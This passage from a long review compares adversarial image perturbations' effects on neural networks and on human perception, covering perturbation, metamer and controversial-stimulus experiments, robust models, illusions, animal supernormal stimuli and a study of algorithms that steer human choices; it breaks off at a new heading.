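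The bias grew with the budget and was still reliable at a budget of two levels. In the third design, people's choices at that budget matched the networks' prediction on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in computing the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3%. Images that swayed this kind of network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29). When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

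### Why a comparison reveals what a label hides

A simple model explains how a change can bias comparisons without affecting what people call a picture. Suppose that when a viewer looks at a vase, the evidence for "vase" exceeds the evidence for "cat" by an average of 5 units, and that this lead varies randomly between looks with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer will say "cat" only when random variation eliminates the lead, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. A perturbation that adds 0.07 units of evidence for "cat" raises this to about 4 times in 10 million, a difference too small for any experiment to detect.

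A side-by-side comparison removes the large lead. Both pictures show the same vase, so the evidence for "vase" is no reason to prefer either one, and only the evidence for "cat" matters. If that evidence also varies with a standard deviation of 1 for each picture, the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2. The viewer chooses the perturbed picture with probability

Φ(0.07/√2) ≈ 0.52,

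where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The same 0.07 units that left the label untouched are enough to produce the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

Even then, researchers need many answers to detect the effect. Each person completed 96 ordinary trials. If these were split equally among the four budgets, 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at the smallest budget. The standard error of the average is about half a percentage point, small enough to detect a two-point shift. One person's 24 answers have a standard error of about ten points, which is too large to detect a shift of that size.

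Image changes can also influence people without their being aware of it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They compare this result to other findings that people use perceptual signals too weak to give them any confidence. Participants can therefore be reliably biased towards choosing "cat" without seeing a cat.

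### Changing the label

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed that some perturbations of moderate size change the category people see in an image. They recruited 119 people online and showed them one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing. Participants then chose, with no time limit, from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

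The guide models were four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the researchers computed one perturbation meant to make people choose any category but the original, and eight more, each aimed at one of the other categories. They tried L2 budgets from 0.1 to 50 for these perturbations. They also used pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each participant pressed buttons at random, and corrected the results for it.

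With a perturbation budget of 30 and the robust model trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect. The table shows how large a targeted perturbation had to be for people to choose the target more than 10% of the time. This threshold is low, but people rarely choose the target when the image is unaltered.

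| Method of changing the image | L2 size needed for the target to exceed 10% of answers |
|---|---|
| Robust model trained at 3 | 9 |
| Robust model trained at 10 | 11 |
| Blending with a photograph from the target category | 47 |
| Standard model | Not reached |

A change with an L2 size of 30 is equivalent to shifting every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by about 20 levels out of 255. Attacks on networks commonly use budgets of 3 or less, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. An image blended with another photograph until the change reaches 30 is still 77% the original, which explains why people still name the original object. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random changes begin to impair recognition only at around 30. People's tolerance of random noise had made their judgements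 seem more stable than they were, much as it does with networks.

The effect also held for pictures from the internet and social media, which were unlike the photographs used in training, with people choosing the target 55% of the time. The researchers could also target two categories at once, and the images often contained recognisable features of both.

Gaziv and colleagues call such a nearby image a "wormhole", because a short step through the space of images leads to a distant category. Their averages suggest that wormholes are common, but do not show that every photograph has one for every category. Images needed only two people's ratings to be included, so the data also cannot establish which changes work on nearly everyone and which depend on the viewer.

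Exposure times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Elsayed and colleagues had offered two explanations for why their effect faded with longer viewing. One was that feedback in the visual system can correct for any perturbation given enough time, but 800 milliseconds should have been enough. The result better fits the other explanation, that some perturbations still work when people look for longer, but the earlier guide models failed to find them.

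### Why the guide model matters so much

The standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, and the researchers set the same limit on image changes for both. As with monkey neurons, the likely explanation is that a standard network's gradients put most of the change into fine patterns that barely affect the viewer. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such patterns, because the attacker can easily reverse them.

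A two-feature example shows the consequence. Suppose people judge an image only by a coarse feature, such as overall shape, while a standard network gives weight 1 to the coarse feature and 10 to a fine one. The change of size 30 that most affects this network's output moves the coarse feature by 3.0 and the fine feature by 29.9. For a robust network with weights of 1 and 0.1, the most effective change of the same size moves the coarse feature by 29.9, so it has ten times the effect on a person.

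The model adversarially trained with a budget of 3 was much better at changing people's answers than the one trained with a budget of 1, and slightly better than the one trained with a budget of 10. Light training may leave too many fine patterns in use, while heavy training may suppress some features that people rely on. Models trained against L∞ changes were also significantly less effective than those trained against L2 changes.

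People needed about twice as large an image change as a robust network did to be disrupted equally often. Either even the best guide model missed something about human perception, or people are more stable than the model. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues also used a transfer attack on the network, testing the changes on a second network of the same type trained from a different random start. As with the monkey recordings, the human figures are only lower bounds on vulnerability. Successful transfer also does not show that people and robust networks divide images into categories in the same way, because a partial match is enough for transfer, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

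Standard networks are of some use for finding image changes that affect people, since Veerabadran and colleagues used them to produce the small biases they found in people's choices. In the evidence model above, a perturbation can add a little evidence for the target even if nearly all of it goes into patterns people ignore. That is enough to affect a close comparison but not a choice among nine categories.

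Veerabadran and colleagues also compared standard convolutional networks with standard self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People saw two perturbed images side by side, one made using each kind of network, with a perturbation limit of 16 levels. They chose the self-attention image as more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for them rose slightly with the difference in edge strength. This fits the idea that a perturbation influences people to the extent that it changes contours and shapes.

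### Have people been fooled, or has the picture changed?

Gaziv and colleagues called their changes small because of their L2 size, but they did not ask participants whether a picture looked altered. A viewer who sees only the altered version, for a fifth of a second, has no original to compare it with, so a change that is fairly obvious side by side may still go unnoticed in the experiment.

An image change with a modest L2 size can still add real evidence of another object. Suppose two photographs are an L2 distance of 130 apart, with the difference spread evenly over the picture. Replacing a fraction p of one with the matching part of the other gives a change of size 130√p. With a budget of 30, p can be about 5%, which is a square of roughly 52 by 52 pixels in a 224 by 224 image and large enough for a small but recognisable bird. This calculation only illustrates what the budget allows,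 since the robust models did not paste in whole pictures.

The results with random noise suggest that the perturbations do add evidence for the target category. When the starting image was pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time. There was no original object to distort, so the information must have come from the perturbation. For some categories, though, the images made from noise were unconvincing. People can pick the closest of nine options on the screen without actually seeing a bird, for example, and the same was possible in Zhou and Firestone's experiments.

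It is hard to decide whether participants who gave an altered image a new label were wrong. In the study by Elsayed and colleagues, the original label was a reasonable standard because people with enough time still gave it. That reason doesn't apply to perturbations from robust models, because people keep giving the new label after looking for longer. A more stable new label is better evidence that the visual system is sensitive to the change, but it also weakens the case for calling the answer a mistake.

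These experiments also do not refute Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture about the bananas and the crocodile. The conjecture concerns changes with an L2 size of at most 3.9, about an eighth of the budget that Gaziv and colleagues needed for their largest effects. Veerabadran and colleagues went below this limit with their two-level changes, but those affected how people compared images, not how they labeled them.

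### Perturbations that help people see

If robust models find features that people use, the same method should make images easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* by using a robust ResNet-50 to strengthen the evidence for an image's correct category instead of weakening it. In one experiment, 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original images to 84% on images enhanced with an L2 budget of 20. Three ordinary enhancement methods, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting, changed the images more but did not significantly improve accuracy.

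Talbot and colleagues then used the enhanced images to teach people unfamiliar categories, either four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. Participants got feedback after every answer. The enhancement started at a size of 8 and halved after each block of training until it disappeared. Some groups also began with images that the model predicted would be easy, and harder ones were added as training went on. The final test used only unaltered images, and guessing would have given 25% accuracy.

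| Training method | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Enhancement that fades over time | 58% | 45% |
| The same enhanced images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier images first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Fading enhancement and easier images first | 60% | 47% |

The combined method also improved accuracy in a third task, distinguishing benign from precancerous colon tissue, and shortened training by 20–23% in all three. The 33–72% improvement that Talbot and colleagues describe is relative to the margin above chance. Accuracy itself rose by 13 percentage points for moths and 9 for skin lesions. The combination was not significantly more accurate than fading enhancement alone, so it is uncertain whether adding the second technique helps.

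These results strengthen the case that robust models change meaningful features. Learners did better on ordinary photographs after seeing enhanced ones, which would be unlikely if the enhancements were arbitrary patterns. In one moth species, for example, the model enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. But it also made harmless moles look too much alike, as smooth, uniform blobs, which could teach students to expect less variety than they will see in patients. The skin images came mainly from people with pale skin, so the enhancements might also exaggerate how a disease looks on pale skin.

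The teaching experiments extend the earlier findings to new categories, and the recognition results also held for vision transformers. Gaziv and DiCarlo worked on both studies, so the teaching experiments are not an independent replication. In the 2025 monkey experiments, Gaziv and colleagues used the same kind of guide model to steer groups of neurons in IT.

### A bias, a new label and an unnoticed new label

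Veerabadran and colleagues found that changes of two levels made one answer slightly more common, though people still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues found that much larger changes led people to choose a different category from a fixed list, even though the original category was on it.

None of these experiments demonstrated that people give an altered picture a new label without noticing the alteration, which would be closest to the weakness of artificial networks. Demonstrating this requires measuring both the label and the noticing in the same person, because separate measurements leave the overlap unknown. If 60% of viewers give the new label and 70% notice the alteration, the share who give the new label without noticing could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

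In a direct test, people would view single pictures for as long as they wanted, name the object in their own words, and then say whether they thought someone had altered the image. Including clean pictures would show how often people wrongly suspect an alteration, and including flipped perturbations would show how much depends on the direction of the change. The test would also need robust guide models and a perturbation budget well below 30, which leaves less room to draw a new object into the picture.

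## Do people and robust machines make the same mistakes?

Perturbations computed on robust models can change what people see, so people and these models must respond to some of the same features. But a perturbation tests only the region around one photograph. A network trained to resist changes of 4/255 to each pixel value sees only images within an L2 distance of 6.1 of a training photograph. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Adversarial training does not directly train the network to classify images outside these small regions. Researchers have used two kinds of synthetic image, model metamers and controversial stimuli, to test whether people and networks agree on images outside them.

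### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to a person because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks. They recorded a network's activity A at one stage in response to a photograph. Starting from random noise, they then adjusted the pixels to minimise

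‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ is the activity that the new image evokes at the same stage. Once the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same label.

An adversarial example shows that a network responds to a change people ignore, while a metamer can show the opposite fault, that the network doesn't respond to a change people would notice. Some insensitivity is unavoidable. A linear stage that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers must be unaffected by changes in at least 148,480 independent directions. A good recognition system should also be insensitive to many changes, such as a shift in lighting. The test is whether a person still recognises the object after changes that don't affect the network's response.

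Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and picked one of 16 icons. Chance accuracy was 6%, and people in an earlier laboratory test had identified about 89% of ordinary photographs. For all ten standard networks, metamers from later stages were harder to recognize, and accuracy was near chance for those from the last stages. Many of those images looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained on unlabelled images, or on pictures with altered textures, were little easier to recognize. Recognition also fell at later stages for two speech networks, when people tried to identify a word from 793 options.

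Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network tested easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised metamers from the late stages less well than photographs, and having only 16 categories to choose from probably inflated their scores, since even a badly distorted image can be enough to rule out most of them. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant).

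Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from the late stages of standard networks. People and other networks largely had trouble with the same metamers, which means that much of what a network wrongly ignores is specific to that network. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these network-specific errors, because other networks recognised the metamers of robust models more often.

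### Making two models disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently place in different categories. In *Controversial Stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed using such images to compare models of human vision. If one model classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person can agree with at most one of them. The experimenter does not need to decide the correct answer beforehand or assume that a perturbation is too small to change it.

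To find an image that A assigns to category a and B to category b, Golan and colleagues started from noise and raised the score

c = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) },

where p_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains category a. They kept images with a score of at least 0.75, so each model had to give its own category a probability of 75% or more and the other category 25% or less.

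Thirty people rated 720 such images of digits, and 60 rated images based on the CIFAR-10 categories. They gave a separate probability for each category, so they could report that an image contained nothing recognisable. They usually did so when two standard classifiers disagreed about the image. The best predictor of people's answers for digits was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well each digit accounts for it. For CIFAR-10, the best was a hybrid of a generative model and a standard classifier, followed by two adversarially trained networks. The hybrid's advantage over those networks came from ordinary photographs, as they did not differ significantly on the controversial images alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

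### Robust models against one another

When both models are robust, a search through pixels often produces images that people cannot recognise. A classifier that labels such an image a lion clearly differs from a person, but it never learned to answer "none of these". The image is therefore weak evidence about whether people and the model put the boundary between lions and dogs in the same place.

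Reznik and colleagues avoided this by searching only among images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling photographs. They used four robust models and eight categories, including lions, golden retrievers and race cars. For each pair of models, an evolutionary search varied 130 numbers that control the picture, two of which set the mixture of two categories. The search tried 22 candidates per round and moved towards those the two models classified most differently. The researchers generated three images for each combination of the six model pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, or 1,008 images.

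Sixty people each judged 168 images, which gave ten judgements per image. They chose between the two categories with no time limit and rated their confidence. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual's choice.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust models | Images targeting that model | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four models | Images targeting two of the other models | 64.6–72.0% |
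| 17 other robust models | All images | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another person | All images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | Images targeting each model | 85.0–86.8% |

The targeted models' agreement with people was no higher on images that all ten people classified the same way, ranging from 45.3% to 54.5%. Agreement also stayed near 50% when people said they were certain. The two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people on a measure that took confidence into account, but the two transformers showed no significant correspondence.

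The four models' average agreement with people has to be about 50%, however human-like they are as a group, because the two targeted models always give opposite answers and every human choice matches exactly one of them. A single model could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model reached 85.5–87.9% agreement. None of the four came close to that with real people, so none was much more human-like than the others on these images.

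The selection of images also explains why models did better when they were not targets. Suppose every model misclassifies 10% of the generated images, and the models' errors are unrelated. If the researchers keep only images on which models A and B disagree, at least one of them is wrong on each image, so each model is wrong on about half. Model C, which was not used in the selection, is still wrong on only 10%.

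If all errors were this individual, the untargeted models should have predicted people's choices much better than they did. On average, 88.1% of people's answers matched the majority choice for the image. A model that agreed with 67.3% of people's answers would match the majority choice on roughly 73% of images, assuming its errors are no more common on the images that divide people. Two such models with unrelated errors would agree with each other on about 61% of images (0.73² + 0.27²). The actual figure for the 17 models was 67.2%, which suggests they share some errors but many others differ from model to model.

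The more robust of the 17 models did not agree with people significantly more often, which fits the results from metamers. But all the models had been selected for robustness to L∞ changes of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues found that models trained against L2 changes worked better for altering what people see, so those models might also classify controversial images more as people do. The study also used just eight categories and a choice between two labels, and the chosen label might only be the less bad description of an odd picture.

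### When people fail on the same images

There is also evidence that robust models and people make similar mistakes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.7% accuracy against a standard set of attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a record at the time. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images.

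The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these (about 280 images, or about 11% of the network's errors), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the other invalid images, the attack had mostly made the original object hard to recognise without producing a clear alternative.

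Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would average about 90% accuracy on the full set, assuming they would correctly label every image the network got right. They also fitted curves to the accuracy of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and these curves also levelled off near 90%. The match is suggestive, but it depends on an extrapolation and on three raters who knew the purpose of the study.

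Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%, while estimated human accuracy rose to 96.5%. Benchmarks therefore exaggerate the difference between people and robust networks, but most of it remains. The invalid images are not all mistakes that people and networks share, because an attack that turns a horse into a convincing picture of something else makes the original label wrong.

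Experiments on hearing also favour robust models. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) reports that robust models predicted responses across the entire human auditory cortex more accurately than standard models did. Their 2026 paper on the subject, which Reznik and colleagues cite, describes the improvement as substantial. These experiments used sounds to compare robust models with standard ones and find which kind is closer to the brain, whereas Reznik and colleagues compared robust models with each other, which reveals the errors that remain. Robust models can therefore be closer to people than standard models are but still be far from matching them.

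### Adversarial images in a brain scanner

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared human brain activity with activity in AlexNet, which had no adversarial training. They scanned three people, one of them a member of the research team, and used 40 photographs and two adversarial counterparts of each. One counterpart looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. The other was the photograph with added noise. People still recognised it, but AlexNet misclassified it.

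In the brain's early visual areas, the similarity between responses largely matched what people saw. The altered photographs evoked activity similar to that for the originals, and the noise images did not. A model fitted to predict brain responses to ordinary photographs also predicted responses to the altered photographs, but failed for the noise images. AlexNet gave the noise images the same labels as the photographs, but this similarity appeared only at its output and not in any intermediate layer.

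This is good evidence that AlexNet and the brain process these images differently, but weak evidence that the brain resists adversarial images. An altered photograph is physically similar to its original, so early visual areas should respond to both in similar ways regardless of what the person perceives. More importantly, the researchers designed every image to fool AlexNet. An equivalent test of the brain would need images designed to fool the person in the scanner.

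### What an equal test would require

Experimenters can't compute a person's gradients, so they can find only the weaknesses that people share with the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of 90% human accuracy, for example, measures how well raters handled attacks designed to fool a network rather than the raters themselves.

The search that Reznik and colleagues used did not need gradients, but with 22 candidates in each of up to 500 rounds, it could evaluate each model 11,000 times to produce one image. Their participants took about six seconds per trial, so a person would need around 18 hours to give as many answers. Each answer would also contain less information, because a network returns exact probabilities, whereas a person makes a single, somewhat variable choice.

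The fairest comparison in their data is between the 17 other models and individual people, since the search targeted neither. The models agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Even this comparison probably favours people, because the researchers selected images that divide robust models. The 17 models differed in their training methods and data, but they were robust to the same kind of attack as the targeted models and may share some of their errors. People would have agreed with one another less if the researchers had selected images that divide people.

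According to Reznik and colleagues, Kriegeskorte's *Deep Neural Networks* (2015) suggested that biological visual systems may also have adversarial weaknesses that differ between individuals. These could remain hidden because it is so hard to target one observer. Most experiments would also miss them because they average over people. An image that always fools one viewer in a hundred raises the average error rate by only one percentage point.

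Feather and colleagues considered a similar possibility for metamers, that each person's visual system might ignore changes that other people notice. They thought this less likely to explain their results because changes to training and architecture had greatly reduced such peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree. That is fair, but it doesn't show that evolution and learning have removed them from people.

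A recent method could make the idea testable. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, generated images during the experiment and used each person's answers to decide how much to change the next one. They changed a picture in 18 directions derived from an adversarially trained network. Participants saw the original and the altered picture for a fifth of a second each, then a repeat of one of them, and reported which one it matched. This measures how large a change must be for a person to notice it, but researchers could adapt the procedure to search for changes that make the person name the wrong object.

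The search would produce false successes. If a person misnames 5% of pictures through inattention, 1,000 harmless candidates will yield about 50 apparent weaknesses. The researchers would therefore have to retest the successful images on another day. They should also show each person images made for other participants, with changes of the same size. If Kriegeskorte's suggestion is right, people will misname images made for them more often than images made for others. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, about 300 answers to each kind of image would usually reveal the difference. Those 600 answers would take a person about an hour at six seconds each.

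If no difference appeared, the search might have been too weak. To check, researchers could run the same search on robust networks, giving it the same number of answers and reducing each one to a single noisy choice. If the search found individual weaknesses in the networks but not in the people, that would be evidence that people are more robust. If it found none in either, researchers could not tell whether the observers were robust or the search was too weak.

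## Are illusions, mimicry and manipulated choices adversarial attacks?

Brains also make systematic mistakes outside experiments with perturbed photographs. People misjudge lines in visual illusions, birds raise cuckoos instead of their own young, and players in simple games keep choosing an option that gives no more reward than the alternative. Such a mistake closely resembles an attack on a neural network if someone or something selected the input to exploit the perceiver, the response is wrong by the perceiver's own aims, and the change to the input is small or goes unnoticed. The selection need not be intentional, since evolution can also select such inputs.

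| Case | Selected to exploit the perceiver? | Wrong by the perceiver's aims? | Small or unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted stripes make a vertical line look tilted | Sometimes | Yes, by a degree or two | No |
| A faint pattern seems to move too slowly | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Flashing pictures trigger a seizure | Rarely | Harmful, but not a misperception | No |
| Gull chicks peck at a striped rod | Yes, by experimenters | Yes, since the rod gives no food | No |
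| Birds raise a cuckoo | Yes, by natural selection | Yes | Often for the egg, not for the chick |
| Well-timed rewards steer choices | Yes, by an algorithm | Yes, at a small cost | Probably unnoticed |

### Two illusions with different causes

A vertical line surrounded by stripes leaning about 15 degrees to the right seems to lean to the left, usually by a degree or two. The leading account of this tilt illusion, which Colin Blakemore and colleagues proposed in 1970, is that neurons tuned to similar orientations suppress one another.

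Suppose five groups of neurons prefer orientations of −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and respond to a vertical line with 20, 60, 100, 60 and 20 spikes per second. The average preferred orientation, weighted by firing rate, is 0 degrees, which is correct. If the surrounding stripes reduce the response of the 15-degree group by 20% and those of its two neighbours by 10%, the rates become 20, 60, 90, 48 and 18, and the average shifts to −1.0 degrees, away from the stripes. The same kind of suppression reduces redundant activity in sparse coding models, so the illusion may be a side effect of a useful process.

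Motion can mislead people for a different reason. A faint pattern usually seems to drift more slowly than a bold one moving at the same speed. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this by supposing that the visual system combines a noisy measurement with an expectation that most things move slowly or not at all. If both follow normal distributions and the expectation centres on zero, the best estimate of the speed is

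v = m · σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²),

where m is the measured speed, σₘ is the noise in the measurement and σₚ is the spread of expected speeds. Let σₚ be 4 degrees of visual angle per second and the measured speed be 10. With a bold pattern and noise of 1, the estimate is 9.4. With a faint pattern and noise of 4, it drops to 5. This account is incomplete, because Peter Thompson and others found that faint patterns can look faster than bold ones at high speeds.

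On this account, the speed illusion comes from a sensible assumption about the world. An ideal observer with the same noisy measurements would make the same error, because the assumption makes its estimates more accurate on average. The tilt illusion is closer to interference, because the stripes change the readout of the line's orientation. But V1 has far more neurons than there are orientations a person can tell apart, so the illusion doesn't require superposition.

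Neither illusion gives an attacker much control. The stripes can shift a line's apparent tilt slightly but cannot make the line look like another object. An illusion may also affect only some judgements. In a size-contrast illusion, an object's neighbours alter its apparent size. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* (2014) found that whether people see this illusion depends on the type of judgement they make. The paper argues that natural selection should favour ways of judging that suppress an illusion when accuracy matters.

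A patterned input can also do harm without misleading anyone. Flashing lights or bold stripes can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy by causing excessive, synchronised firing in the cortex. In December 1997, rapid red and blue flashes in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent more than 600 people in Japan to hospital, most of them children.

### What gull chicks peck at

When a herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's bill, the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen tested which features of the bill matter by showing chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) explains that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the experiment as showing a preference for red. Tinbergen later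 attributed this result to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the data without repeating the experiment.

When ten Cate and colleagues repeated Tinbergen's experiment with replicas of his models, red again failed to come first if they showed it more often, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. Red came first when all the models appeared equally often, so Tinbergen's correction was reasonable, although he had never tested it. But a companion essay found sizeable discrepancies between the record and his later accounts of when and how he did the experiment and what it showed, according to its abstract, which is reproduced by Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate.

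Another finding, which Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck published in 1950, is a better parallel with adversarial attacks. Chicks pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a model of a parent's head. Biologists call such a stimulus supernormal because it evokes a stronger response than the natural one. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, confirmed the effect in a related species. In one test, chicks pecked 20.9 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 10.4 times at a model head.

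Ross-Smith then gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes added 6.7 pecks, red colour 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. These sum to 10.9, close to the 10.5 extra pecks for the complete rod. The chicks responded roughly as a linear readout would, with each feature adding its own amount. This didn't hold in another test, in which the chicks pecked quickly at everything and the difference between the rod (22.0 pecks) and the normal head (20.1) was not significant.

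Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill seen from below. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of that view, which attracted no more pecks than a side view. The chicks might instead have an inborn preference for food that looks like a worm, or the response might be an accident of how their nervous system works.

Such an accident would not be surprising, because animals that learn to respond to one stimulus and ignore another often respond most strongly to a third that differs even more from the ignored one. Psychologists call this peak shift. A linear readout gives a similar result because its total keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of the weights, even beyond anything the animal has encountered. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (2019), a review of mate choice, describes neural-network models in which biases in recognising signals seem inevitable.

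The rod shows that an artificial input can exploit a simple rule. Because it looks nothing like a gull's head, it is more like the abstract "fooling images" that networks label as objects than like a slightly altered photograph.

### When evolution does the searching

Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which lose some or all of their own young if they raise the cuckoo. A host may reject the egg, and cuckoos whose eggs are rejected leave fewer descendants. Over many generations, this works like an attack without access to gradients, in which each egg is a query and the host's decision is the answer. Many cuckoo species have evolved eggs that closely resemble their hosts' eggs.

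Hosts evolve defences as well. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens studied the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird that raises the young of another parasite, the cuckoo finch. Each female prinia lays eggs with her own colour and markings, and is more likely to reject an egg that looks different. A cuckoo finch egg that one female accepts may therefore be rejected by another. This variation limits transfer between victims, whereas attacks on the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues transferred because the networks had arranged their features alike. Rejecting eggs is also risky, because an overcautious host may throw out its own, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

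Cuckoo chicks look little like the host's young, but many hosts still feed them. Earlier experiments suggested that the chick's begging call acts as a supernormal stimulus that makes the host bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this in barn swallows, which common cuckoos rarely use as hosts. Recordings of cuckoo chicks didn't increase feeding. Male swallows fed their young less often when they heard the recordings, and females did too, but only if the recorded chick had grown up with a more usual host, the Oriental reed warbler. Evolution may have tuned the call to particular hosts, so it does not transfer well to others.

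Some mimicry exploits no flaw in the victim's neural code. The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* releases the same compound that females of one wasp species use to attract males. Males try to mate with the flower and pick up its pollen. No sense of smell could distinguish the flower from a female wasp by that compound alone. An adversarial photograph, by contrast, still contains the information needed to identify it correctly, since a person can do so from the same pixels. Mimicry is evidence of a perceptual weakness only if the victim sensed enough to tell the mimic from the real thing.

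### Training an algorithm to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a guide model to manipulate people's choices. They collected people's decisions in an ordinary version of a task. They then trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict each person's next action from what had happened so far.

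Next, they froze the network and trained a second algorithm, the adversary, to control what the network experienced. The adversary learned by trial and error, earning points when the network behaved as the researchers wanted. Training it directly on people would have taken far too many trials. Finally, new volunteers did the task while the adversary controlled what they experienced. This makes it a transfer attack, because the adversary was trained on a model of people and then used on people.

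| Task | People used to train the network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key except when a rare shape appears | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) | The adversary earned more, or made earnings more equal, than a random partner did |

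In the task with two squares, the adversary decided before each choice whether either square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and people received a reward only if they chose a square on a trial when it carried one. The recurrent network tracked each person's choices, so the adversary could adapt to them. It rewarded the target square early on, then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. If someone tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without reward, the adversary put the other square's next reward on the trial when they were likely to go back.

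The attack depended on training the adversary against the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Against the network trained on people, this adversary drew only 58% of choices to the target. The adversary designed for people drew 55% of the Q-learning algorithm's choices to the target.

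In the key-pressing task, 90% of the 350 trials called for a press. The adversary could change only the order of the trials and received no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. These mistaken presses are clear errors by the person's own aims, but the adversary added only about two per person. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

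In each of the investment task's ten rounds, the person received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own profit returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalise earnings, used early repayments to encourage investment and then shared the proceeds. If someone invested 10 units, for example, returning a third of the resulting 30 left both sides with 20. So the same method can steer people towards cooperation as well as loss.

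### Later tests of the same task

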